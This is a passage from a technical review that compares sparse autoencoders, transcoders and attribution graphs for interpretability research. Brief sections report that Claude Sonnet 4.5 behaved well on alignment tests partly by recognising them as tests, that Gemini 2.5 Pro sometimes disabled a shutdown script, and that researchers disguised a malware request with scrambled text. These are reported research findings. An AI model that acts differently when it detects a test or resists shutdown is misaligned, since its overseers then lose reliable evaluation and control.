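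Once the features are grouped, the account is fairly simple. The words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the word's first letter in the right position of the acronym. Those features activate others that promote "DAG" as a whole, and both sets raise the score of the final token. Other features mark that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that an N has already appeared. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it acts mainly by shaping attention patterns, which the graph leaves out.

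People do this grouping by hand, which takes much labour and judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate it by clustering features with similar write directions or similar connections, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They choose groups to suit the claim they want to illustrate and leave readers to judge whether the groups are sensible. Another researcher could divide the same graph differently. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the manual work.

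### Checking by intervention

The graph describes the local replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions.

With a CLT, even making the change is awkward. A feature at layer 1 writes to layers 2, 3 and beyond, but what it writes at layer 2 may already alter the original MLP's output at layer 3. Adding the feature's full effect at every layer could therefore count some of it twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method they call constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate the altered MLP outputs for that range once, hold them fixed, and let the model run normally after that range. They also keep attention patterns at their original values.

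In the acronym example, the researchers reversed the sign of every feature in a supernode. Reversing "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA", as the graph predicted. Reversing the supernode that promotes A as the second letter had only a minor effect on the output, and a clear effect required a change five times as strong. That supernode contains one feature, while the corresponding supernode for D contains six.

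Such tests are easier to pass than they may seem. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a direct edge is almost certain to pass, because with attention frozen the intervention repeats the linear calculation that produced the edge. The intervention is a real test only of the later effects. If the graph has A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word, then suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically, and the test is whether C also weakens and the word becomes less likely. For each supernode, the researchers also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the output, which makes a positive result more likely.

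Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested for such an indirect path in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They gave open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", because the word after it will be "accountant". In graphs built from per-layer transcoders, features for "accountant" were already active at the end of the prompt, and they fed into features that promote "a" or "an".

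When Hanna and Ameisen set the "accountant" type of feature to zero, performance fell on prompts that called for "an". When they multiplied such features by five on prompts where a model had failed, the model became much better at choosing "an". Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Neither intervention made much difference on prompts that called for "a", the more common article. They then repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. The effects became much weaker, which supports the path in the graph, where the features for the planned word work partly through the features for the article.

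This is better evidence than a direct edge could provide, but it concerns one small piece of grammar. A few successful case studies can't show whether replacement models generally follow the same steps as the original model.

### Open tools and dictionaries

Researchers outside the large laboratories can now carry out all of these steps. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open library that computes, prunes and displays attribution graphs and runs interventions, and tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Neuronpedia offers the same functions in a web browser. Its users had made more than 7,000 graphs by the time Lindsey and colleagues wrote their post, and in 2026 it added graphs that also trace attention. Most users won't need to train a dictionary. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the Python package index, lists ready-made CLTs for Gemma-2-2B,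 Llama-3.2-1B and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, and per-layer transcoders for Qwen-3 and for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes instructions for loading transcoders from Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released *CLT-Forge*, a library for users who want to train their own CLTs, and used it to train one with about a million features on Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on one machine with eight H100s.

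## Three views on whether the newer methods answer the critique

Most participants in this debate accept the experimental results against SAEs but disagree about what they imply for transcoders, crosscoders and attribution graphs. Some think transcoders model the right thing and SAEs did not. Others think the benchmarks tested SAEs on a task for which they were never the best tool. Still others expect the newer methods to fail in the same ways, because they also rely on a sparse learned dictionary.

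Several people have contributed to more than one of these views. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind co-wrote the transcoder paper with Dunefsky and Chlenski, and also co-wrote the two most influential negative studies of SAE probing. Shabalin argued in a co-written paper that transcoders beat SAEs, and later co-wrote one of the strongest cases against transcoders.

### The computation view: SAEs modelled the wrong thing

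On this view, the aim is to explain how a model produces a behaviour. That requires a circuit, a small set of connected parts that accounts for most of the behaviour. Dunefsky and colleagues argue that SAEs cannot supply one when an MLP is involved, because of the neurons that lie between two SAE features (charge 4). Tracing all of these neurons makes the circuit too large to read, and approximating them gives an explanation that covers only a single prompt.

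For example, an experiment on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames, read before the MLP, helps activate a later feature, but not whether a feature for English surnames could do the same on another prompt.

Dunefsky and colleagues conclude that the problem was the training target, so they change the target and keep the sparse dictionary. They say this works only if the transcoder is sufficiently faithful to the MLP and its features are sufficiently interpretable. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose add that the new target makes the features easier to interpret, so researchers would lose nothing by switching.

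Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic chose transcoders over SAEs for much the same reason, but they defend the tracing procedure more firmly than the dictionary. They call current sparse coding methods an imperfect way of identifying features, and think someone will probably develop a better method than the cross-layer transcoder. The tracing procedure can also use plain neurons in place of the transcoder.

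These concessions make the position harder to refute, because if a transcoder is defective, a researcher can replace it with something better and keep the rest of the procedure. But they also make the position a weaker defence of transcoders in particular, since the procedure could succeed without any learned dictionary.

The computation view directly addresses charge 4 (representation without computation). Its holders can also set aside much of charge 1 (practical tasks), because a probing test measures how well a dictionary represents a concept, not how well it describes a computation. The view is a weaker answer to the charges about reconstruction error and non-canonical features. A transcoder is trained under the same pressure towards sparsity as an SAE, and its loss rewards matching the MLP's output, whether or not the transcoder computes that output by the same steps.

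### The discovery view: the benchmarks asked the wrong question

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the fullest case that the negative results are real but narrow. They sort the published results by whether the researcher knows the relevant concept beforehand. In a detection task, the researcher specifies a concept, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and asks for a classifier. Steering and unlearning also begin with a specified concept. SAEs lost to other methods on these tasks. They have done well on tasks where the researcher is trying to find out what the relevant concept is.

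A concept can count as "unknown" here even if it is familiar. The researcher knew what surprise is, for example, but did not know that it predicts how many people click on a headline.

One of Peng and colleagues' two main examples is a method for generating hypotheses from a collection of texts with a measured outcome, such as headlines and their readership. The researcher trains an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, picks out the features that predict the outcome, and has a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis of the form "headlines that mention X get more engagement". Peng and colleagues report that this produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting of a language model, and that human raters found them more helpful.

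Their other example comes from Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model wrote a rhyming couplet with "grab it" at the end of the first line and "rabbit" at the end of the second. Features for "rabbit" and for words with the right rhyme were already active at the end of the first line, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. Anthropic found these features with a cross-layer transcoder. Peng and colleagues count transcoders as a kind of SAE, so their argument covers at least some of the newer methods, and one of their two best examples depends on a transcoder.

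They give reasons why a dictionary should do worse with known concepts and better with unknown ones:

- Probes on SAE features start at a disadvantage, because the SAE has already lost information.
- Prompting is a strong way to steer because developers have trained language models to follow instructions.
- Neither probes nor prompts offer a natural way to list concepts that nobody has specified, whereas a dictionary provides a long but manageable list to search.
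- Unreliable features do less damage in discovery. Once a feature has suggested a concept, the researcher can label the data for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without the feature. In detection, every miss counts as an error.

Discovery does require precise features. If the "rabbit" feature had responded to all animals, it would have provided little evidence about whether the model planned its rhyme.

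The distinction fits the published results well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing those results, and comparisons with baselines are still needed. They report one for hypothesis generation. For the couplet, they cite intervention experiments, which support the explanation but don't show that another method would have missed it. They also accept that SAEs may yet prove useful for known concepts, and that some researchers think problems involving known concepts matter most.

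### The argument under DeepMind's post

A similar dispute had already arisen in the comments on a post by Smith and colleagues, which reported that SAE probes did worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful intent. Marks argued that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not the hypothesis Smith and colleagues had in mind. If such classifiers don't generalise better, he argued, even a flawless dictionary won't help, and the result counts against interpretability in general as much as against SAEs.

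Another commenter under the post questioned the choice of concept. Harmful intent, as a benchmark defines it, is a human category. The model might use a slightly different one, which the commenter called "schmarmful intent", that almost always matches the human one. An SAE that had found the model's own concept would then score worse than a probe trained on the human labels, even though interpretability researchers ought to want the model's concept. The commenter suggested predicting the model's future behaviour instead, for instance whether it will refuse a request after reading only part of it.

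Marks's position differs slightly from that of Peng and colleagues. He guessed that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from discovering problems nobody anticipated. He put more weight on cases where a researcher knows the concept but has no data that isolates it. In earlier work, he and his co-authors studied a classifier trained on biographies in which gender was correlated with profession. They reduced the classifier's reliance on gender by reading the SAE features and removing those related to gender, without using any examples labelled for gender.

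This is a known concept, so it is an unpromising case under Peng and colleagues' distinction, yet an ordinary probe can't do the job without labels. However, Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text had since worked well on the same task. A commenter in the thread also doubted that the problem would arise often in practice, since researchers could put the effort into collecting better data instead.

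In their post, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind answered that if SAEs are eventually to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. They also argued that people care about detecting harmful intent, whether or not the task suits SAEs. One of them added in the comments that a close second place would have been acceptable, but the size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

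The same exchange included a reminder that SAE researchers had originally hoped to find unexpected concepts, represent each one crisply and, ideally, decompose the whole activation. Claiming only that SAEs help discover concepts is weaker than claiming all three. Another reply described SAEs as one more unsupervised technique, comparable to clustering, and praised the cross-layer transcoder papers for accepting that the features aren't the model's "true basis". The writer still wanted evidence that dictionaries lead to better hypotheses than methods that need less compute and no access to the model's internals.

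Smith and colleagues conceded part of Marks's argument, writing that, in hindsight, they were much less sure that even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on data unlike its training data. That weakens their probing result as evidence about the dictionary's quality, but not the practical conclusion that someone who wants to detect harmful intent should use the probe. The two sides still disagreed about what dictionaries are for. One of the DeepMind researchers wrote that most of the good applications of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses, and saw arguments both for and against making that the field's central focus. Marks expected more from SAEs in cases where the concept is known but the data to isolate it are missing.

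### The inheritance view: the successors keep the old faults

The third view is that changing the training target leaves the main problem in place, because a learned dictionary has the same drawbacks whether it reconstructs activations or imitates an MLP. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) list these drawbacks in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The dictionary only approximates the model, so part of the computation ends up in error terms that nobody can interpret. Its features split into narrower ones and absorb one another. Applying it throughout a model's training takes extra computation.

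Researchers accepted these drawbacks because they believed that individual neurons mixed too many concepts to be useful. Arora and colleagues think this belief was never tested fairly in circuit tracing. Earlier comparisons often used the MLP's output as the "neuron" baseline, but each entry in that output vector mixes contributions from many neurons. The individual neurons are one step earlier, where the MLP applies its nonlinearity to each one separately, which encourages meaningful quantities to align with single neurons.

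They also object that Ameisen and colleagues did not run the simplest comparison, which was to keep their tracing algorithm and replace the cross-layer transcoder with neurons. Ameisen and colleagues instead reported a baseline that sets weakly active neurons to zero.

Arora and colleagues used neurons one step earlier and a different attribution method, and found circuits about as small and as faithful as those built from SAE features. They recommend that researchers try everything they can with neurons before turning to a learned dictionary. Neurons are already part of the model, so they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. But a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, so they still have to be grouped and described.

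Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, make the argument directly against transcoders. They report that many transcoder features are near-copies of single neurons, and that most of the others are less stable across training runs and less faithful to the MLP. They doubt that dictionary learning can separate overlapping concepts within one layer's neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski still see a use for transcoders in clarifying what particular neurons do. They also find that transcoders isolate some very specific concepts that no single neuron does, though they are unsure whether the model itself represents those concepts. Their evidence on cross-layer transcoders, the kind Anthropic uses, is preliminary and comes from only two such transcoders.

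### DeepMind's pragmatic approach

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar scepticism by another route. In late 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and chooses a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress on that problem. Under a rule Nanda and colleagues call "method minimalism", the team begins with prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and tries something more complex only when these have failed.

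Nanda and colleagues apply this standard to their own past work on SAEs. For much of 2024, they tried to improve the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and they now find it hard to say what they learned. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody knew how to interpret a smaller but nonzero error. They learned much more from proxy tasks, including that SAEs are good at unsupervised discovery. They think that when a researcher already knows what to study, it is better to build a dataset for it.

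Their main example of a simple method comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. A team led by Jack Lindsey, a lead author on the circuit-tracing paper, subtracted a single steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. According to Nanda and colleagues, SAEs did not beat the plain steering vector.

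In another case, DeepMind researchers wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They read its reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they needed no access to its internals.

In a footnote, the team extends its lessons about SAEs to transcoders and crosscoders, in which it had found "similar strengths and weaknesses". The post gives no measurements for these, so this is weaker evidence than the tests on SAEs. The team still says that anyone who already has trained cross-layer transcoders, and can easily make attribution graphs, should treat them as standard tools. It objects to adopting a complicated method before trying a simple one.

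Critics reply that proxy tasks reward quick results. One commenter argued that nobody could have explained in advance how Newton's or Darwin's work would prove useful. A later essay, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, calls the approach appealing but "quietly broken". Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the most important insights and want some of the field to pursue it, but they think too many interpretability researchers already do.

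### Six points on which the views part

The three views are partly compatible. A researcher could think that transcoders fix charge 4, that they are best used for discovery, and that neurons would often work just as well. But each view depends on particular answers to six questions that experiments can address.

1. **Feature quality.** The computation view requires transcoder features to be at least as interpretable as SAE features, because a graph of unreadable nodes explains nothing. For discovery, features have to be precise enough to suggest the right concept, but they can miss some of its instances. The inheritance view predicts that splitting, absorption and instability persist, or that the good features are mostly ones the neurons already provide.

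2. **Error.** If most of the influence in an attribution graph passes through error nodes, the computation view fails in practice. Discovery can tolerate a large error, since a researcher can learn something from an incomplete list of concepts. The inheritance view needs the error to remain substantial and to contain things that matter to the model's behaviour.

3. **Mechanism.** The computation view stands or falls here, because a transcoder that matches an MLP's output by different steps would repeat the failure it was meant to correct. Someone generating hypotheses about headlines can ignore the question. Someone explaining a model's behaviour can't, but can check each explanation separately by intervention. Evidence of different steps would strengthen the inheritance view, though DeepMind's version of it doesn't depend on them.

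4. **Need for a learned dictionary.** Ameisen and colleagues can afford to lose this point, since their procedure also runs on neurons. They would then have to show that transcoders make the graphs simpler by enough to justify the training. The discovery view needs dictionaries to reveal concepts that neurons and cheaper methods miss. Arora and colleagues need neurons to do about as well.

5. **Reality of the differences crosscoders find.** Researchers use crosscoders to look for features that are present in one model and absent from another. This is a clear case of searching for the unknown, so the discovery view needs the differences to be real and not products of training the crosscoder. On the inheritance view, many would be artefacts, or a simpler comparison would find the real ones too. The computation view has little at stake, and its own argument even counts against crosscoders that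 only rebuild activations, as SAEs do.

6. **Practical use.** The discovery view needs dictionaries to beat other methods on tasks where the concept is the answer, and losses on ordinary probing do it little harm. DeepMind's approach predicts that simple methods will usually do as well for less. The computation view could be right about mechanisms without any practical gain, but to satisfy the DeepMind authors its holders would need cases where an attribution graph led to something that prompting, probing and steering had missed.

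## Whether transcoder features are better than autoencoder features

One dictionary's features can be better than another's because they are easier for a person to describe, because the dictionary reproduces the MLP's output more closely, or because they are closer to the units the model really uses. Researchers have compared transcoders and SAEs on all three criteria, and the results differ.

### A blind rating by hand

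In an early comparison from 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues drew 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both at layer 15 of Pythia-410M, a small open model. They shuffled the features and judged each one by the texts on which it was most active, without knowing which dictionary it came from. They rated 41 of the transcoder features interpretable, 8 possibly interpretable and 1 uninterpretable, compared with 38, 8 and 4 of the SAE features.

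With 50 features on each side, a difference of three could easily be chance, and Dunefsky and colleagues claimed only that the two kinds were about equally interpretable. The difference was clearer in how many of the interpretable features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, with 16 from the SAE and 6 from the transcoder. Such features are easy to label, but their labels give little information beyond the token itself.

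They also compared accuracy on three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, by measuring how much worse each model predicted text when a dictionary's output replaced an MLP's. At equal sparsity, the transcoders did at least as well as the SAEs. However, the researchers had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both, so the SAEs might have done better with a learning rate tuned for them.

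### Automated scores

Rating by hand is too slow for dictionaries with a hundred thousand features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses language models instead. An explainer model reads 40 short passages on which a feature is active, with the active tokens highlighted, and writes a brief description of the feature. For example, one feature was active on phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and the explainer described it as marking words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.

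A scorer model then receives the description and has to predict the feature's behaviour on passages the explainer did not see. There are several versions of this test:

- **Detection.** The scorer reads whole passages and picks out those on which the feature is active.
- **Fuzzing.** Each passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature.
- **Simulation.** The scorer predicts how active the feature is at every token, and the score is the correlation with the true values. This is an older test and takes more compute.

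Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes, so researchers often average the two scores. For example, a description that names the right tokens but misses the context required for the feature to activate can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

All three tests measure what activates a feature, not what it writes. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found an SAE feature that made Gemma-2-9B produce words about reputation but activated on inputs with no simple pattern. Its detection score was only 0.6, although its effect on the output was easy to describe. Leaving out the output matters more for transcoders, whose features can read one thing and write another. The same researchers proposed an intervention-based test that would measure the effect on the output, but the main comparison of SAEs and transcoders did not use it.

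The scores also depend heavily on the details of the procedure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) states in its subtitle that pipeline choices dominate the variance of automated interpretability scores. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and the useful comparisons are those within a single study.

### Readability against lost accuracy

Paulo and colleagues made such a comparison in 2025, training SAEs, plain transcoders and skip transcoders on the MLPs of Pythia-160M. On three larger models they trained only SAEs and skip transcoders. They scored about 500 features from each dictionary on detection and fuzzing, using equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so guessing would score about 50%. The last column of the table below gives the rise in the model's prediction loss when the dictionary's output replaces the MLP's. Every dictionary listed has 32 active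 features per token.

| Model | Dictionary | Fuzzing (%) | Detection (%) | Rise in loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | SAE | 74.6 | 70.2 | 1.10 |
| Pythia-160M | Transcoder | 85.4 | 78.7 | 1.23 |
| Pythia-160M | Skip transcoder | 86.4 | 80.9 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-410M | SAE | 78.4 | 72.7 | 0.49 |
| Pythia-410M | Skip transcoder | 89.5 | 83.8 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | SAE | 77.2 | 71.7 | 1.50 |
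| Llama-3.2-1B | Skip transcoder | 85.7 | 79.4 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SAE | 80.5 | 75.8 | 1.60 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Skip transcoder | 84.6 | 79.6 | 0.53 |

The transcoder features were easier to describe in every model, though by only about four points in Gemma-2-2B. Their descriptions also remained more accurate on passages where the features were only weakly active. This is encouraging because a feature can seem to represent one thing in its strongest examples but respond to a mixture of things when it is weakly active.

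*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* reports mixed results on accuracy. On Pythia-160M, the plain transcoder raised the loss slightly more than the SAE did. The gap was wider with 64 active features, where the transcoder raised the loss by 1.46% and the SAE by 0.79%. This is odd, since a transcoder with more active features should do better than one with fewer. Only the skip transcoder beat the SAE on both accuracy and interpretability, at all three dictionary sizes that Paulo and colleagues plotted (32,768, 65,536 and 131,072 features). Part of its accuracy comes from the unlabelled skip path.

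Part of these gaps may come from where the features read rather than from the training target. The SAEs read the MLP's output while the transcoders read its input, and the automated scores depend only on when a feature is active. Dunefsky and colleagues avoided this problem in their blind rating by training the SAE on the MLP's input, and they found almost no difference between the SAE and the transcoder. Neither study rated both input-trained and output-trained SAEs, so the explanation remains open.

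The other reason is that some of the SAEs were weak baselines. On Gemma-2-2B they explained only 17–22% of the variance in the MLP's output, while the skip transcoders explained 67–82%. On Pythia-160M, where the SAEs explained at least 75%, the plain transcoders matched them at one of six layers and did slightly worse at the other five.

Paulo and colleagues recommended replacing SAEs trained on MLP outputs with skip transcoders, and their results support this. But most of the probing tests behind charge 1 used SAEs trained on the residual stream, and they did not compare transcoders with those.

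### A language model with known units

Nobody knows the true units of Pythia or Gemma, so a readable feature might still be an artefact of training the dictionary. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, got round this by training a language model whose units are known. It has five layers and learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each of its MLPs computes

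$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{out}\,\mathrm{TopK}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{in}\,x)\bigr)$$

where TopK keeps the eight most active of 8,192 neurons and sets the rest to zero. The output is always a sum of at most eight known vectors, each scaled by the activation of its neuron.

Those neurons are a sensible standard only if they are interpretable. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina checked this with a version of the detection test. In the sparse model, 100 randomly chosen neurons scored 0.866, while neurons from an ordinary model with the same prediction loss scored 0.605. One neuron in the sparse model responds to loud noises, and another responds to the lesson a character learns at the end of a story.

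The researchers then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the model's middle layer. Both had 8,192 features with eight active at a time, exactly like the MLP itself. Both had the MLP's output as their target. To measure recovery, they found the closest write direction in the dictionary for each true neuron and averaged the cosine similarities:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\,\cos(v_i, r_j)$$

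Here $v_i$ is the vector that neuron $i$ writes, $r_j$ is the write direction of feature $j$, and $N$ is the number of neurons. A perfect dictionary would score 1. Random directions would score about 0.23, because among 8,192 directions in a 256-dimensional space, one always lies fairly close to any given vector.

The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was 0.010, against 0.038 for the SAE. Its write directions matched the true ones with an average cosine of 0.709, against 0.465. The researchers repeated the test with other sparsity settings and three random seeds for each:

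| Sparsity setting | Error, transcoder | Error, SAE | Match, transcoder | Match, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active on average | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder did better every time, but it did not find the true units exactly. A cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and the match for read directions was lower, at 0.564. The averages also don't show whether the transcoder found most neurons roughly, or some precisely and others hardly at all.

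### Why predicting the output may help

The transcoder did better even though the SAE had the easier task. The SAE receives its target as its input, and its decoder could have learned the true write directions. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina think that an SAE trained only on reconstruction can learn directions that fit the geometry of the outputs but don't match the neurons that produced them.

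Suppose two neurons often fire together but respond to different input patterns. An SAE receives only the sum of their outputs, which it can divide in several ways that fit about equally well. A transcoder also has to predict from the neurons' input how strongly each part should be present, and a feature with one read direction cannot follow both patterns. Mixed features therefore reduce a transcoder's accuracy more than an SAE's, which pushes the transcoder towards separating the two neurons' contributions.

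But this model also suits transcoders unusually well, because its sparse MLP has the same form as a transcoder. A transcoder feature can copy a neuron's read direction and compute its activation exactly. An SAE feature has to use a single dot product to recover that activation from the MLP's output, which mixes up to eight overlapping vectors.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina reply that the advantage persisted when the transcoder's sparsity rule differed from the model's, so that the transcoder could no longer copy the MLP exactly. This answers only part of the objection, because in every setting the transcoder still had to imitate a short list of units that each take a dot product with the input, and an ordinary MLP has no such list. The results on Pythia-160M suggest that this difference matters. There the plain transcoder reconstructed the MLP's output no better than the SAE did, whereas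 in the sparse model its error was about a quarter of the SAE's. The advantage in reconstruction is therefore probably due in good part to the model's design. It is not known whether transcoders would also be better at finding true units in an ordinary MLP.

The same paper contains most of what a harder test would need. The researchers trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, and each of its neurons mixed roughly 150 of the sparse neurons. The features in superposition are therefore already known, but the researchers report no SAE or transcoder trained on this MLP. They also note that a model this small, trained on children's stories, has few features for abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world.

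### A matched comparison in an image generator

*DifFRACT* compares SAEs and transcoders in FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion model that processes the text prompt and the image in separate streams. It trains three SAEs and three transcoders for each stream in an early, a middle and a late block, which gives six settings. Within each setting, the SAEs and transcoders have the same architecture and training procedure. Both estimate the MLP's output, so their errors are directly comparable.

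At matched sparsity, the transcoders' error was comparable to or modestly lower than the SAEs' in all six settings. These were plain transcoders on ordinary MLPs, and the small difference is more consistent with the Pythia results than with the large gap in the sparse model.

The comparison covers only sparsity and reconstruction error. *DifFRACT* describes many transcoder features, including one for reflections in water and mirrors and another for hands gripping objects, but it doesn't show SAE features for comparison. It displays only 256 of the 49,152 features in each transcoder, selected by a score that favours sharp peaks of activity. The examples therefore show that some transcoder features are readable, but not how common such features are.

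### Splitting, absorption and seeds

Researchers have studied the faults behind charge 3 much less in transcoders than in SAEs. Absorption is the best covered of these faults. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, explains how to detect it with a linear probe. Suppose a probe for words starting with S responds strongly to "short", but the dictionary's "starts with S" feature is inactive. If another feature is active, such as one for the word "short", and its direction aligns with the probe, it has probably absorbed the general concept.

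Paulo and colleagues ran a standard test of this kind, based on first letters, at 18 layers across three models. The SAE had the lower absorption score at 11 layers and the skip transcoder at 7. The scores varied widely between layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, the SAE scored 80.7 and the skip transcoder 4.7 at the first layer, but at layer 14 they scored 0.1 and 52.0. The paper's introduction lists absorption among the improvements, but its results section calls the two methods similar and the measurements noisy, which fits the numbers better. Paulo and colleagues had not expected an improvement, because a transcoder changes only the training target. They suggest using Matryoshka training for transcoders as well, but in the sparse model it gave the worst match to the true neurons for both methods.

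Splitting is harder to judge, partly because it isn't always a fault. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a muddled feature for "bank" that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. The closest evidence for transcoders comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski, who counted how many features matched each neuron in a public transcoder for Gemma-3-4B with 262,000 features. A matched neuron typically had two, usually one for its positive activations and one for its negative ones. So features that copy neurons seldom split into many pieces, even in a large dictionary. The count doesn't cover features that match no neuron, which are most of the dictionary.

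Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the features without a matching neuron varied more between training runs with different seeds, but a matched comparison with SAEs still seems to be missing. The three seeds in the *Sparse Transformer* experiment gave almost identical average scores, so the average is reproducible, but two dictionaries could reach the same average with different features.

A high interpretability score also doesn't show that features are stable. Gerasimov and colleagues point out that SAE features can receive plausible descriptions even when they don't recur across seeds. The sanity checks with largely random SAEs are another reason to be cautious about these scores.

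### The effect on charges 3 and 4

On present evidence, charge 3 (non-canonical features) applies to transcoders nearly as much as to SAEs. Better descriptions of features don't answer it. The *Sparse Transformer* result is direct evidence on the charge and favours transcoders, but it comes from one layer of a model built in a form that suits them. Absorption looks no better in transcoders than in SAEs, and instability remains.

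Charge 4 (representation without computation) concerned the training target, so comparing features cannot settle it. The comparisons do remove a practical worry, because a researcher who switches from an SAE on an MLP's output to a transcoder gains direct connections between features and doesn't seem to lose readability. Accuracy falls slightly or not at all, and a skip transcoder can even improve it if the researcher accepts an unlabelled path.

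Each connection between learned features depends on both a write direction and a read direction, so errors in either affect it. In the *Sparse Transformer*, the transcoder recovered read directions less well than write directions. The test also covered only one layer, so it could not show whether the connections between learned features match those between the real neurons.

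## Reconstruction error and what an attribution graph leaves out

Transcoders also leave part of their target unexplained, so charge 2 (reconstruction error) applies to them too. The problem grows when researchers trace a computation through a whole model, because each layer works on what the earlier layers produced. Attribution graphs at least show the error as separate nodes, so a researcher can measure how much an answer depends on it.

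### Errors that build up across layers

The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on their 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, averaged over the layers, and an L0 of 88. With no correction, the replacement model built from this CLT agreed with the original model on only 50% of the test prompts. Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7% and an L0 of 235.

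Moderate errors can have this effect when they accumulate across layers. If each of the 17 replaced MLPs independently had a 4% chance of spoiling the answer, the answer would survive with probability $0.96^{17}$, or about 0.50. Real errors are not independent, and they can make one another worse because the CLT was trained only on the original model's undistorted activations.

The 50% figure also depends on the choice of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues sampled passages from a public text collection and kept only the tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excludes easy tokens, on which the two models would probably agree more often. But it also excludes tokens that the original model got wrong, where it is often unsure and a small error could easily change its top choice. Agreement on ordinary text could therefore be higher or lower than 50%.

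Agreement improved with larger CLTs and was higher for CLTs than for per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that the test is hard because one error anywhere in the computation can ruin the result.

### The price of exact agreement

The local replacement model matches the original model exactly on its one prompt only because error nodes add back whatever the CLT missed. When a researcher traces a path back to an error node, the explanation stops there.

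On some prompts, error nodes hide nearly everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Features related to refusal were active where the model's answer began. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request. This did not surprise them, because the prompt was very unlike typical text and the CLT was likely to predict the model's activity badly. It is still a serious limitation for safety research, since unusual inputs are often the ones that most need explaining.

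### Two scores for a graph

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. They compute both from the rescaled edges used in pruning.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from paths starting at the prompt's tokens. The rest comes from paths starting at error nodes. If you walk backwards from the output, choosing each incoming edge with a probability equal to its share of the incoming influence, you will end at a token or an error node, because only those have no inputs. The replacement score is the probability that you end at a token.

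The completeness score considers only the direct inputs of each node. It averages the share of input that does not come from error nodes, and gives more weight to nodes with more influence on the output:

$$C = \frac{\sum_t b_t\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t b_t}$$

Here $e_t$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from error nodes, and $b_t$ is the influence of node $t$ on the output. This score gives partial credit to a path that runs through several features before ending at an error node, whereas the replacement score gives it none.

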